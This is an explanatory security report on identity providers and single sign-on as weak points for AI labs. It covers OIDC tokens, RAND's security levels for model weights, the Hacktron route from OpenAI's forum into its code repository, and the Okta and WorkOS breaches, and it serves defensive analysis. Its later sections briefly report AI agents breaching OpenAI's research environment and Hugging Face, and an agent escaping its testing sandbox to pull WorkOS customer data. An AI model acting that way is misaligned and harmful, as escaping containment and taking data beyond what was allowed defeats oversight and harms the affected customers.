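# Identity providers and single sign-on as single points of failure for AI labs

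## How single sign-on works and why so much depends on it

Single sign-on (SSO) lets employees use one login for many separate applications. An employee proves their identity once to a central service called the identity provider. That service then issues signed statements, which email, chat, code repositories and cloud consoles accept instead of checking the employee's identity themselves. An application that accepts these statements is called a relying party. Microsoft Entra ID and Okta are widely used identity providers.

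Single sign-on concentrates trust, because anyone who controls the identity provider, its signing keys, or a statement it has already issued can also enter the applications that rely on it. For most companies, the likely result is a costly data breach. A lab that trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, also holds the model files, which a thief could copy and keep using. The security of those files therefore depends partly on the lab's identity system, meaning the account directory, identity provider, keys and administrators that together control access.

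### One login, step by step

The sequence below follows OpenID Connect, a common standard for web logins set out in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023). Suppose an employee opens the company's document library in a browser.

1. The library finds no active session for this browser. It redirects the browser to the identity provider with a request that contains the library's registered identifier, a return address and, usually, a random value called a nonce.
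2. The identity provider compares the return address with those the library registered in advance. The two must match exactly, so that nobody can divert the answer to another site.
3. The identity provider checks the employee's credentials, for example a password and a hardware security key. The standard leaves the method to the provider. If the employee has already logged in that morning, the provider can skip this step, and the employee sees no login page at all.
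4. The identity provider confirms that the employee, or an administrator acting for the company, has agreed to share the employee's details with the library.
5. The identity provider sends the browser back to the library with an authorization code, a short random string.
6. The library contacts the identity provider directly, server to server, and exchanges the code for tokens. A token is a piece of data that grants access when presented. The one that matters here is the ID token, the signed statement about the login.
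7. The library checks the ID token, finds the matching account and opens its own session, usually by placing a cookie in the browser.

Using a code keeps the tokens out of the browser, where malicious software might read them. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical guidance, requires that each code work only once and recommends that it expire within five minutes. This protection is limited because the session cookie from the last step is stored in the browser.

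An ID token is a short list of fields with a digital signature attached. The example that Sakimura and colleagues give has eight:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | server.example.com (in full, an https address) | Issuer: the identity provider that made the token |
| sub | 24400320 | Subject: the employee's identifier at that provider, which the provider never reassigns |
| aud | s6BhdRkqt3 | Audience: the application for which the provider made the token |
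| nonce | n-0S6_WzA2Mj | The random value from the application's request, returned unchanged |
| auth_time | 1311280969 | When the employee last logged in, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| iat | 1311280970 | When the provider issued the token, here one second after the login |
| exp | 1311281970 | Expiry, here 1,000 seconds after issue |
| acr | a label ending in "silver" | How strong the login was, on a scale the parties have agreed |

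The relying party checks these fields before it lets anyone in. The issuer must be the provider it expects. The audience must include its own identifier, so that a token made for the chat tool can't be used to open the document library. The current time must be before the expiry, and the nonce must match the one in the request, which makes it harder to reuse an old token. The identity provider also signs the token with a private token-signing key, and the relying party verifies the signature with the matching public key. Sakimura and colleagues let an application that fetched the token directly from the provider rely on the encrypted connection instead of the signature, but Temoshok and colleagues require the signature check every time.

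All of these are checks on the token. The relying party takes no part in the login, so, as Temoshok and colleagues point out, it cannot determine independently how strong that login was and must rely on what the provider reports. One threat they list is a compromised identity provider that issues a token for someone who never properly logged in. That token has the right issuer, audience, dates and signature, so the relying party accepts it. Temoshok and colleagues warn that successful attacks on a provider can spread in this way to the applications that rely on it, and advise those applications to monitor for malicious accounts themselves.

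### Standards, tokens and sessions

Three standards come up repeatedly in accounts of breaches. OAuth 2.0, published in 2012, lets one application get limited access to another on somebody's behalf, as when a scheduling tool reads an employee's calendar. The standing permission that allows this is called an OAuth grant. OAuth alone carries no information about who logged in or how. OpenID Connect is a layer on top of OAuth that adds this information in the ID token. SAML, the Security Assertion Markup Language, is older and serves much the same purpose as OpenID Connect, using a signed document called an assertion. In the usual web version of SAML, the assertion travels through the browser, where an attacker has more chances to capture and replay it. Temoshok and colleagues advise against that route where another is available. Many business applications still use SAML, however, so a typical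 identity provider supports both SAML and OpenID Connect.

The standards distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that person may do. ID tokens and SAML assertions are used for authentication, and access tokens for authorization. In practice, the identity provider often influences both, because it can include group memberships and other attributes in its statements, and an application can base permissions on them. Some applications let the provider determine all access rights. An attacker who edits a group in the directory may therefore gain new rights in an application as well as entry to it.

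Token types also differ in how long they last, which largely determines how useful each is to a thief. Vendors and their customers set these lifetimes.

- An ID token is evidence of a single login and needs to last only until the application has read it, which is a matter of minutes.
- An access token opens data or functions at an application's programming interface. It lasts 3,600 seconds in the sample response that Sakimura and colleagues print, and about an hour is common in practice.
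- A refresh token lets an application obtain new access tokens without sending the employee back to the login page. It commonly lasts for days or months.
- A session token, usually a cookie, keeps an employee logged in to one application or to the identity provider itself. Hours or days are common.

Most of these are bearer tokens: they work for whoever holds them, with no proof that the holder is the owner.

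Temoshok and colleagues note that an application's session will in most cases far outlive the statement that started it, and that ending a session at the identity provider does not necessarily end the sessions at the applications. If a security team logs an intruder out at the identity provider, the intruder may still have access to the document library.

### What a lab gains from single sign-on

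Labs use SSO despite this concentration of risk mainly because the alternative is usually worse. Without SSO, each application keeps its own passwords and login rules, and the weakest gives attackers an easy way in. SSO lets a lab protect every connected application at once by requiring hardware security keys at the identity provider, and monitor logins in one place. Employees also have fewer credentials to manage, and Temoshok and colleagues treat the fatigue of managing many as a real usability problem.

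The other large gain is that when someone leaves, an administrator can close one account to stop them from starting a new session at any connected application. However, sessions that are already open may continue. Many applications also create their own record of a user at the first login, and these records accumulate unless the identity provider signals that the person has left. As a fallback, Temoshok and colleagues suggest removing these records after a period of disuse, for example 120 days for an application that people normally open every week.

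Security specialists regard SSO as a basic security measure. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists SSO and multifactor login among the measures for the lowest of its five security levels. It draws on interviews about protecting models from theft with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. At the lowest level, it also recommends existing security products over home-made ones, because an organization that builds its own is more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones. The experts largely agreed on the measures for the two lowest levels.

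### Five things an attacker can take

An attacker can get past this system by stealing something it already accepts as proof of access, without breaking any cryptography. There are five main things to steal.

Of the things an attacker could steal, a live session gives the least access. A thief who copies an application's session cookie from an employee's browser can use that application as the employee, without a password or security key, because the employee has already logged in. A stolen session at the identity provider gives wider access, because the provider will issue new tokens for each application the employee may use, unless the application requires a new login.

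A standing grant is a permission that an employee or administrator has given to another application, such as a meeting assistant that reads calendars and files. Whoever steals that application's refresh token can use the permission for as long as the grant remains in force, without logging in or involving the employee. The terms of the grant limit the damage, so a thief with permission to read calendars can read only calendars. But an administrator can approve a grant for a whole organization, which would let the thief read everyone's calendars.

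Stealing the token-signing key gives an attacker much broader access than stealing one employee's account. The attacker can forge a token for any user and log in as that user to every relying party that accepts the key. The identity provider plays no part in these logins, so its records may not show them.

An attacker with administrator rights in the directory, the database of accounts, groups and rights, can achieve a similar result by more ordinary means. They can reset a password, register a new security key on someone else's account or add an account to a privileged group. They can also set up federation, in which one identity system accepts logins from another, with a system they control. The identity provider then issues genuine tokens to the attacker. If an application automatically creates an account for anyone with a valid token, the attacker can even log in as an invented employee.

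The last is a machine credential, which is a key, token or certificate that a program uses to identify itself. It gives access to whatever the program is allowed to reach, often without going through the sign-on page, and nobody is present to confirm the login with a second factor. Machine credentials matter especially at a lab because the programs that train and run a model must read its weights constantly, while people seldom need to. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require flexible access to the full set.

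RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might steal model weights. Two of its nine categories, compromising existing credentials and undermining the access control system, overlap substantially with attacks on single sign-on. Its experts disagreed relatively little about how feasible these attacks are, but far more about physical break-ins, supply chain attacks and spies, which no identity system can prevent by itself.

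### Model weights and the attackers who might want them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they encode what it can do. Most of a lab's spending goes into producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The stolen copy runs without the lab's restrictions or monitoring.

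Theft of model weights is also very hard to undo, because a lab can't recall a copied file the way it can cancel a stolen password or replace a stolen signing key. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and it cited leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. However, a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes longer and is easier to notice than stealing a password.

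How much protection a lab needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions and renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but real access. OC4 is the standard operation of a leading state hacking group or intelligence agency, with about 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state. The most capable countries can mount more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the few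 operations that matter most to those countries, with around 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Standard nation-state operations therefore call for SL4, while SSO first appears at SL1. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

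## How researchers crossed OpenAI's sign-in system, and what labs disclose

In July 2026, three security researchers got from OpenAI's public help forum into the company's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They used logins that OpenAI's identity provider had already approved and a standing permission that connected one application to another, and they needed no employee's password or security key.

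The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal (known online as rootxharsh), Mohan Pedhapati (s1r1us) and Rahul Maini (iamnoooob), work for Hacktron AI, a small firm in India according to the CBS News report *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They published their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), seven weeks after OpenAI fixed its flaw.

### From the help forum to the code repository

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a discussion platform, and the company behind Discourse hosts it. Members can use a "Sign in with OpenAI" button, which sends them to OpenAI's identity provider and back. A complaint on Discourse's support site about login errors suggests that the button uses OpenID Connect, the standard behind the login sequence in the previous section. The researchers chose the forum because of this button. As rootxharsh and colleagues explain, they suspected that whoever controlled the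 forum could find a way into OpenAI's other services.

The forum passed certain uploaded photos to an image decoder that lacked a year-old fix, and a specially made image let the researchers run their own code on the server. They wrote the exploit with Anthropic's Claude. The Opus 4.8 model failed to produce a reliable version, but the newer Opus 5 succeeded within hours of its release on July 24.

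Control of the forum would normally have exposed little beyond forum accounts and messages, but a second flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-on configuration, allowed the damage to spread. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that this flaw let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, without those people doing anything further. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which reads and edits software on a user's behalf. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers found users' authentication tokens on the forum server, some of them belonging to OpenAI employees, and were surprised to discover that ChatGPT accepted them.

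OpenID Connect includes an audience check to prevent this, so ChatGPT should reject an ID token made for the forum. Either OpenAI gave the forum tokens that could do more than confirm who a member was, or its other services accepted tokens intended for the forum. In both cases, OpenAI was responsible for the fix. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, relays the researchers' conclusion that Discourse was incidental and that an attacker could have used any other service with the same login equally well.

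One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's organization on GitHub, a service that stores and manages code. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a pull request (a proposed change for others to review) in OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. They proposed a harmless edit to a documentation file so they could prove their access without reading anything sensitive. OpenAI did not accept the edit.

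| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23, 2026 | The researchers start to examine how the forum handles uploaded images |
| July 25, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum |
| July 25, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through Bugcrowd, the platform for OpenAI's bug bounty program |
| July 25, 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, open the pull request, update their report and stop |
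| July 25, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix on its side, about 14 hours after the first report |
| July 28 | Discourse publishes a security advisory |
| September 1 | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |
| September 13 | Hacktron publishes its account |

OpenAI apparently took the forum offline for a time, because a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community dated July 27 announces its return.

In a comment on the bounty, OpenAI wrote that its program had explicitly excluded testing against the forum, and that the payment recognized the finding on OpenAI's side, not the actions against Discourse. Companies often exclude servers that belong to somebody else because they can't give permission to attack them. But according to 凤凰网, the program also offers a safe harbor that protects researchers who try to break in from being held responsible. Leaving the forum out therefore discouraged well-meaning testers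 from examining a site whose logins reached employee accounts, while criminals had no reason to respect the exclusion. Trent also objects to the amount, because a malicious buyer might have paid far more for a route into the monorepo. A larger bounty would have been a better reward, but the forum would still have been excluded from the program.

### Why a help forum could open employee accounts

Each link in the chain has an ordinary purpose. A shared login spares forum members, including employees, a second password. Codex can't work on OpenAI's code without access to it. A reviewer who looked at one link at a time could easily have missed the path the links formed together.

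Companies also tend to protect a site according to the data it stores. A help forum stores little secret data, so handing it to an outside host seems reasonable. But this forum's server also held tokens that worked elsewhere, which made it as valuable to an attacker as the most powerful account that had logged in.

The problem began at one of the least important applications, rather than at the identity provider, and spread to more valuable ones because they shared that provider. A lab therefore needs to limit what its identity provider gives each application, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually control one of them.

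OpenAI's employees also had accounts in the same login system as its customers. According to Ory's *Fortifying the Front Line*, OpenAI uses the vendor's identity software for logins to a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes its research systems as using Microsoft's Entra ID instead. If both descriptions were accurate in July 2026, the researchers did not have to get past the login that protects the research systems. An employee's ChatGPT account was enough, because the employee had already connected it to internal code.

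Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that the flawed sign-on system also manages staff access to sensitive internal systems, which would make the flaw much more serious. However, the researchers demonstrated access only through ChatGPT and Codex, and their route would have worked even if every other staff system had a separate login.

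Stronger login checks would have made little difference. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a brand of hardware security key, to protect its employees and infrastructure from phishing. The researchers did not have to pass that check, because the tokens they found came from logins employees had already completed.

From inside the employee's Codex account, the researchers could reach a lot of code at once. Plumb explains that GitHub lets an organization limit an application to selected repositories and make its tokens expire after an hour, but these permissions apply to whole repositories. They can't stop an application that is working on one folder of a monorepo from reading another. GitHub can also require reviews and automated checks before anyone merges a change, but those rules don't restrict reading. This is a serious gap for a lab whose code contains valuable research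 methods, because a thief can copy the methods without changing anything.

Trent argues that a lab should separate forum logins from product logins, so that a token from one never works on the other. This would be less convenient for members. A lab could keep the shared sign-in button if the forum received only a short-lived statement of the member's identity that no other service would accept.

Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania whom Plumb interviewed, advises security teams to establish which identity each coding agent uses and what that identity can read and change. He would then give agents their own identities, short-lived credentials and the narrowest possible permissions. A separate identity would not have been enough here, because someone who controls an employee's Codex session can still give the agent instructions. Narrower permissions would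 have limited what the agent could do in response. Avakian also suggests keeping code that needs a different level of protection out of a shared monorepo, so that access to the monorepo doesn't expose it.

Hacktron's three researchers went from the first discovery to the repository in under three days. Trent puts the AI usage fees for their wider investigation, which covered several other companies, at less than $3,000. Neither figure includes the researchers' wages or the months they had already spent studying AI companies, so any comparison with RAND's attacker categories is rough. Still, their resources were much closer to those of OC2, RAND's category for a lone professional, than to those of a state intelligence agency, and they reached a repository that would probably interest such an agency.

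### What the researchers did not reach

The researchers did not reach any model weights. According to 凤凰网, people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient, and that it should not contain weights. Their account is weaker evidence than an inspection of the repository would be.

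OpenAI examined its GitHub records afterwards and found "limited" reading of metadata and code changes in private repositories. The researchers say they did not read source code. Both statements can be true because opening a pull request involves reading some information about the repository. The researchers also said they could theoretically have reached other services, including Slack and email, through other connected accounts, but they did not test this.

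It is not public whether access to the repository could have led to the weights. An attacker might find a credential left in the code, or make a malicious change that later runs on a system with permission to read weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that it guarded against both by keeping credentials in dedicated key management services, restricting who could start the automated processes that build its research infrastructure, and requiring several people to approve code before deployment. Hacktron's test doesn't show how well these measures work, because the researchers stopped at a proposal that nobody merged. It is also not public whether the measures covered this repository in 2026.

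### Ordinary cloud services at a frontier lab

One argument against a frontier lab running on the same cloud services as any other business is that attackers can rent the same product and practice on it. Plumb reports that Hacktron's researchers got their exploit working on their own hosted Discourse site before they used it on OpenAI's. A lab also inherits its vendors' mistakes, including old components that it may not know it depends on. And ordinary services are useful partly because they connect easily to one another, which gives an intruder more places to go.

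There is still a good case for using vendor-hosted software, because a vendor can repair every site it hosts at once. When rootxharsh and colleagues published their account, Discourse had already patched its hosted customers, but organizations running their own copies had to rebuild them, and an update through the web interface might not have been enough. A lab with its own copy of the forum could have stayed vulnerable for longer. RAND prefers existing security products to home-made ones for a similar reason.

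The more damaging of the two flaws also lay in OpenAI's sign-on configuration. If OpenAI had replaced Discourse with its own forum, an intruder there could have exploited the same flaw. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for isolating ordinary services than for abandoning them. A lab can reasonably buy its forum from a vendor if a complete takeover of the forum gives access to nothing else.

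This reasoning is harder to apply to the identity provider, because a lab can't isolate it from the systems whose logins it controls. If a lab buys its identity provider as a cloud service, the important question is which systems accept the provider's tokens, and whether they include the weights environment (the systems that store model weights or can read them unencrypted).

### What OpenAI has published about its identity system

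OpenAI disclosed some of its identity arrangements on June 5, 2024, when it described the security of the supercomputers that train its models. They ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI said Entra ID was the basis for managing identities on them. It valued Entra ID for features that a lab would otherwise have to build: risk-based checks at the start of a session, controls on the use of tokens, and detection of unusual logins. These supplemented OpenAI's own detection tools.

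After logging in, researchers still had to request access to some resources through AccessManager, a service OpenAI had built. A written policy for each resource determined who could approve a request, and storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person. Permission to use sensitive resources expired after a set period unless the researcher renewed it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to people who might otherwise have asked for a broad one, and humans checked the result. These measures reduce the number of employees who have access to weights at any moment, and so the number of accounts an attacker could steal to reach them.

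Other controls applied even to someone with valid permission. OpenAI connected the storage for weights to its research environment through private network links, which reduced the storage's exposure to the internet. It also blocked outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list. A thief with a researcher's login would still have had to find a way to get the files out. However, OpenAI introduced its list of protections for weights with the words "may include", so some of them may not have been in place.

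The storage for weights also required authentication and authorization through Azure, so access to the weights depended on the identity provider. The approval rule protects well against a thief who has one researcher's account. It may protect much less against an attacker with administrator rights in Entra ID, who could also take over the approvers' accounts or try to change permissions on the storage directly. How well it works in that case depends on whether approvers have to prove their identity by some means outside Entra ID, which OpenAI did not explain in the post.

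Two later OpenAI job advertisements, *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* and *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, are less specific. They describe one team that builds the access controls for model weights, customer data and critical systems in several cloud environments. The 2024 post covers research systems on Azure, so it probably describes only part of the current arrangement. One team could run several directories, but if the same administrators could change permissions in every environment, an attacker who compromised one administrator might cross between nominally separate environments.

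In August 2026, OpenAI described its wider security plans after another incident. AI agents had broken into its research infrastructure and then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents combined several weaknesses, including credentials leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the incident to more urgent work on monitoring and containment.

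One of the planned measures bears directly on the forum case. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. The link between forum logins and employee accounts was one such connection. Searching for whole paths also makes sense because each step in the chain looked harmless. The article mentions access controls only in a list of core practices, alongside patching and network isolation, and gives no details of how OpenAI has changed them. In September, Brockman said that a serious security audit had found some serious problems, which the company had fixed.

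These statements leave out several basic facts. OpenAI did not say in 2024 whether its research systems had their own Entra ID tenant, a separate customer area within Microsoft's service, or shared one with email and office work. It also did not say who could change that tenant's settings, or how staff would get in if Entra ID failed or an attacker controlled it. OpenAI has confirmed a fix for the forum flaw, but that does not show whether employees can still connect their ChatGPT accounts to internal code.

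OpenAI openly withheld the details of its detection systems in the 2024 post, with good reason, because an intruder who knows what a lab monitors can try to avoid it. There is less reason to withhold broad facts, such as whether the weights environment has its own tenant. A capable intruder would probably discover this soon after getting in, while outsiders need it to judge how much one stolen administrator account could expose. OpenAI reported that an outside consultancy had tested the defenses of its research environment, but it did not name the firm or publish the results in the post.

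## Breaches of companies that supply sign-in services

A lab that buys its identity provider as a cloud service also depends on the supplier's employees, contractors and internal tools. Intruders got into support or sales tools at Okta in 2022 and 2023, and in 2026 at WorkOS, whose customers include several AI labs. The 2023 Okta breach did the most damage, because the intruder found working administrator sessions in the customer support system.

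### How support files gave access to Okta customers

When a customer reports a problem, Okta's support staff often ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which records the traffic between a browser and a website. Bradbury explains in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that these files help staff reproduce a fault but can also contain cookies and session tokens. A complete recording includes the session cookie because the browser sends it with each request.

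An intruder had access to Okta customers' support files from September 28 to October 17, 2023. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) traces this to a service account (an account meant for software) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that Google account. Okta thinks the intruder most likely compromised the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices.

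The intruder reached files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some of the HAR files contained session tokens, which the intruder used to hijack sessions at five customers. Three of the five published their own accounts of the incident: the password manager company 1Password, the security vendor BeyondTrust, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

BeyondTrust's administrator used FIDO2, a login standard that resists phishing because its cryptographic keys work only on the genuine site. FIDO2 could not stop the intruder because the stolen cookie came from a session where the administrator had already logged in with the key.

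BeyondTrust (2023) reports that an Okta support agent asked a BeyondTrust administrator for a HAR file on October 2 to help with an ordinary support problem. Within 30 minutes of the upload, someone tried to use the administrator's session from an IP address in Malaysia. The attempt failed because BeyondTrust allowed access to Okta's administration console only from devices it managed. Okta's main dashboard also required a further login check.

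However, Okta's API accepted the stolen cookie under a more general session policy. The intruder used it to create an account named like BeyondTrust's existing service accounts. BeyondTrust disabled the account before anyone could use it. Repeating the login check before a sensitive action can therefore stop an intruder with a stolen session, but only if the check also covers the API.

### Customers raised the alarm

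1Password and BeyondTrust detected attacks before Okta knew it had been breached. Cloudflare detected one later, before Okta had warned it. TechTarget's *1Password stops attack linked to Okta breach* (2023) summarizes 1Password's findings, and *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) describes Cloudflare's findings.

| Customer | Date of detection | How staff noticed | What the intruder did |
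|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | September 29 | An IT employee received an email about a list of administrators that they had not requested | Requested the list and tried to connect an outside identity provider; both attempts failed |
| BeyondTrust | October 2 | Monitoring tools flagged unusual administrator activity, including a session with no matching login | Created an account, which BeyondTrust disabled |
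| Cloudflare | October 18 | The security team detected the activity in its own systems | Used a session with administrator rights and compromised two employee accounts; Cloudflare contained the attack |

1Password contacted Okta one day after the intrusion began. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, assured the company that there had been no unauthorized access on Okta's side. 1Password then focused on the employee who had uploaded the file.

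BeyondTrust concluded by October 3 that Okta's support system was the likely source and asked for Okta's security team. Because BeyondTrust used FIDO2, investigators could rule out a phishing site that captures a session during login. Okta did not disable the service account until October 17, which was 18 days after 1Password's report.

Part of the delay arose because Okta's support software created one type of log entry when someone opened a file from a support case and another when they opened it from the general Files tab. The intruder used the tab, but Okta's investigators searched the records linked to cases and missed the downloads for 14 days. On October 13, BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta searched for it and identified the service account three days later.

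The stolen tokens still worked after that account was disabled. On October 17, Okta revoked the tokens in the files it knew the intruder had taken, but its logs were missing the intruder's final hours of access. It found more files on October 19 and revoked their tokens too. Cloudflare detected an attack on its systems on October 18, between the two rounds. Zaman and colleagues infer that the intruder still had access to Okta's support system that day, but the intruder could also have used a token copied earlier. An intruder later entered Cloudflare's systems with other credentials from the Okta breach that Cloudflare had failed to replace.

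1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare said the attacks did not affect their customers. But all three sell security products, so they were probably better prepared than most Okta customers to notice a misused session. A company with weaker monitoring might have learned about an intrusion only when Okta notified it. The other two affected companies have not given public accounts.

### A list of people worth impersonating

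In late November, Okta announced that the intruder had also taken contact details for nearly everyone who used its support system. The intruder ran a report containing these details on September 28, the first day of the breach, according to Okta's notice as reproduced in upnorth's forum thread *Hackers Stole Access Tokens from Okta's Support Unit* (2023). For 99.6% of the people listed, the only contact information was a name and email address. Okta discovered the theft two months later, after manually recreating the reports the intruder had run.

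A list of people from Okta's support system is more useful to an attacker than the names of IT employees found on professional networking sites, because many of the people on it administer Okta for their employers. They may also find a message about a real support product plausible. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that 6% of Okta's customers, more than 1,000 companies, still let administrators log in without a second factor. At those companies, a phished password alone could give an attacker control of the identity provider.

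Attackers had already targeted these administrators between July 29 and August 19, 2023, when they compromised four Okta customers, including Caesars Entertainment, according to TechTarget. They persuaded IT help desks to reset the second factors on highly privileged accounts. They also connected their own identity provider to victims' Okta tenants, which would let them log in as other employees. The intruder at 1Password tried to make the same kind of connection, although 1Password had no evidence that the two campaigns were related.

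### What Okta changed, and what its earlier fixes had missed

Okta blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its work laptops and added monitoring to its support system. It also introduced an option that makes administrators log in again when their network location changes. That option would probably have interrupted the intruder's session from Malaysia, although an intruder on the administrator's own network could pass the check. Binding a session to a device gives stronger protection.

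After the outside firm Stroz Friedberg finished its investigation, Okta announced further options, including administrator rights that last only as long as a task and a second factor for high-impact actions in the console. It also said it was changing administrator access to its help center and how long the center keeps data. Many of the product changes protect a customer only if its administrators turn them on.

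The service account needed better protection. Software can't normally respond to a request for a second factor, but Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, argued that Okta could have limited which network addresses the account could connect from and regularly replaced its credentials. The address limit might have made the password useless to someone outside Okta's network. Employees will sometimes save a password in the wrong place, so a supplier should make sure that this mistake alone doesn't expose its customers' files.

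Okta had already tightened its support operation after an intrusion in January 2022. The intruder used remote desktop software to control the computer of a support engineer at Sitel, a contractor, which was already logged in to Okta's tools. Okta (2022) initially calculated that the intrusion could have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total. Okta (2022) later concluded that the intruder had controlled the computer for 25 minutes and viewed two customers' tenants, but had not managed to change settings or reset a password or second factor.

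Okta's security team received an alert about the engineer's account on January 20 and suspended the account about 70 minutes later. But customers did not learn of the incident until March 22, after the hacking group LAPSUS$ published screenshots. Sitel owned the computer and had hired the investigators, so Okta had to wait for information about an intrusion into its own support tools. Okta received a summary on March 17 and later admitted that it should have acted on the summary faster.

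In response to the 2022 breach, Okta ended its relationship with Sitel, took over management of the devices that contractors used for support, and limited what support engineers could see. By October 2022, Okta (2022) reported that these changes were complete. They addressed the weaknesses that the intruder had exploited, but the 2023 intruder used a password from an Okta employee's personal account.

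The two cases also show a limit of giving support staff narrow permissions. In 2022, the engineer's tools could not create users or download customer databases, which also restricted the intruder. The service account in 2023 had a limited role too, but it could open files containing administrator sessions, which gave the intruder much more power than the support role did.

### The WorkOS incident

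WorkOS sells software that companies build into their products to let business customers log in through the customers' own identity providers. In March, WorkOS (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Cursor and Perplexity as customers. This kind of product mainly handles logins by a lab's customers, but the breach of OpenAI's forum showed that a weakness in a customer login system can also expose employee accounts.

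The incident involved an internal tool that combined records from WorkOS's sales, support and customer communication systems. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed unauthorized access to October 25 and the bulk retrieval of records to October 30. WorkOS attributes the activity to a security researcher's AI agent that escaped its testing environment. The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and had not shared it.

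WorkOS identified four gaps in the tool's protection:

- Anyone on the internet who found the tool's programming interface could send requests to it.
- The interface accepted a predictable credential intended for local software development, and WorkOS had no control that kept this credential out of the live system.
- The interface did not limit how fast a user could request records.
- Monitoring missed the activity for five days. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system only after the bulk retrieval had finished.

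The agent needed only the exposed interface and the predictable credential to get in, but the other gaps made it easier to take a lot of data unnoticed. Tools that staff regard as leftovers can hold the same customer records as their replacements, and this one was still on an old platform after WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to one with stronger controls.

The records included names, job titles, phone numbers, summaries of sales calls, support discussions and excerpts from customers' Slack conversations. They also included information about how well customers' login connections and directories were working, which an attacker could use to write a convincing message about a real login fault. WorkOS did not list passwords or session tokens among the exposed data, but people sometimes paste secrets into support conversations, so affected customers had reason to check what their staff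 had sent.

Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that WorkOS closed internet access to the tool on October 30 and to all its internally developed tools the next day. WorkOS also replaced or revoked credentials for connected services. On November 3, it began testing its internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the AI hacking framework the researcher had used. It did not say how many customers the incident affected or whether they included any of the labs it had named.

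### What a customer can and cannot control

None of the three investigations found a breach of the supplier's core login service. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence of access to the company's production services, and an outside forensics firm later confirmed that the incident affected only sales and support data. Okta also said that its production service was unaffected in 2023. Okta's statement is accurate about the service's own defenses, but the five hijacked sessions were real sessions on it, and the intruder used one to create an account there.

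Support and sales tools are attractive targets because they hold many customers' information in one place, and a supplier may guard them less carefully than its login service. A lab assessing a supplier should therefore ask about these tools as well as the main product, and about what the supplier's support staff can do inside a customer's tenant.

Even a careful customer can't control where a supplier's employees save passwords, which events the supplier's support software logs, or how quickly the supplier investigates a warning. BeyondTrust had to ask Okta for records that could confirm its suspicions, and the records it received on October 13 contained discrepancies. Customers can negotiate for faster notification, but this helps only once the supplier has recognized the breach.

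A customer has more control over the material it sends. Okta advises customers to remove cookies and tokens from HAR files before sharing them. This is sensible, but it relies on an administrator doing it correctly every time. Okta could also remove the cookies and tokens when a file arrives. An administrator can reduce the risk by recording the HAR file from an account with fewer privileges, if the problem can be reproduced there, and ending the session before uploading the file.

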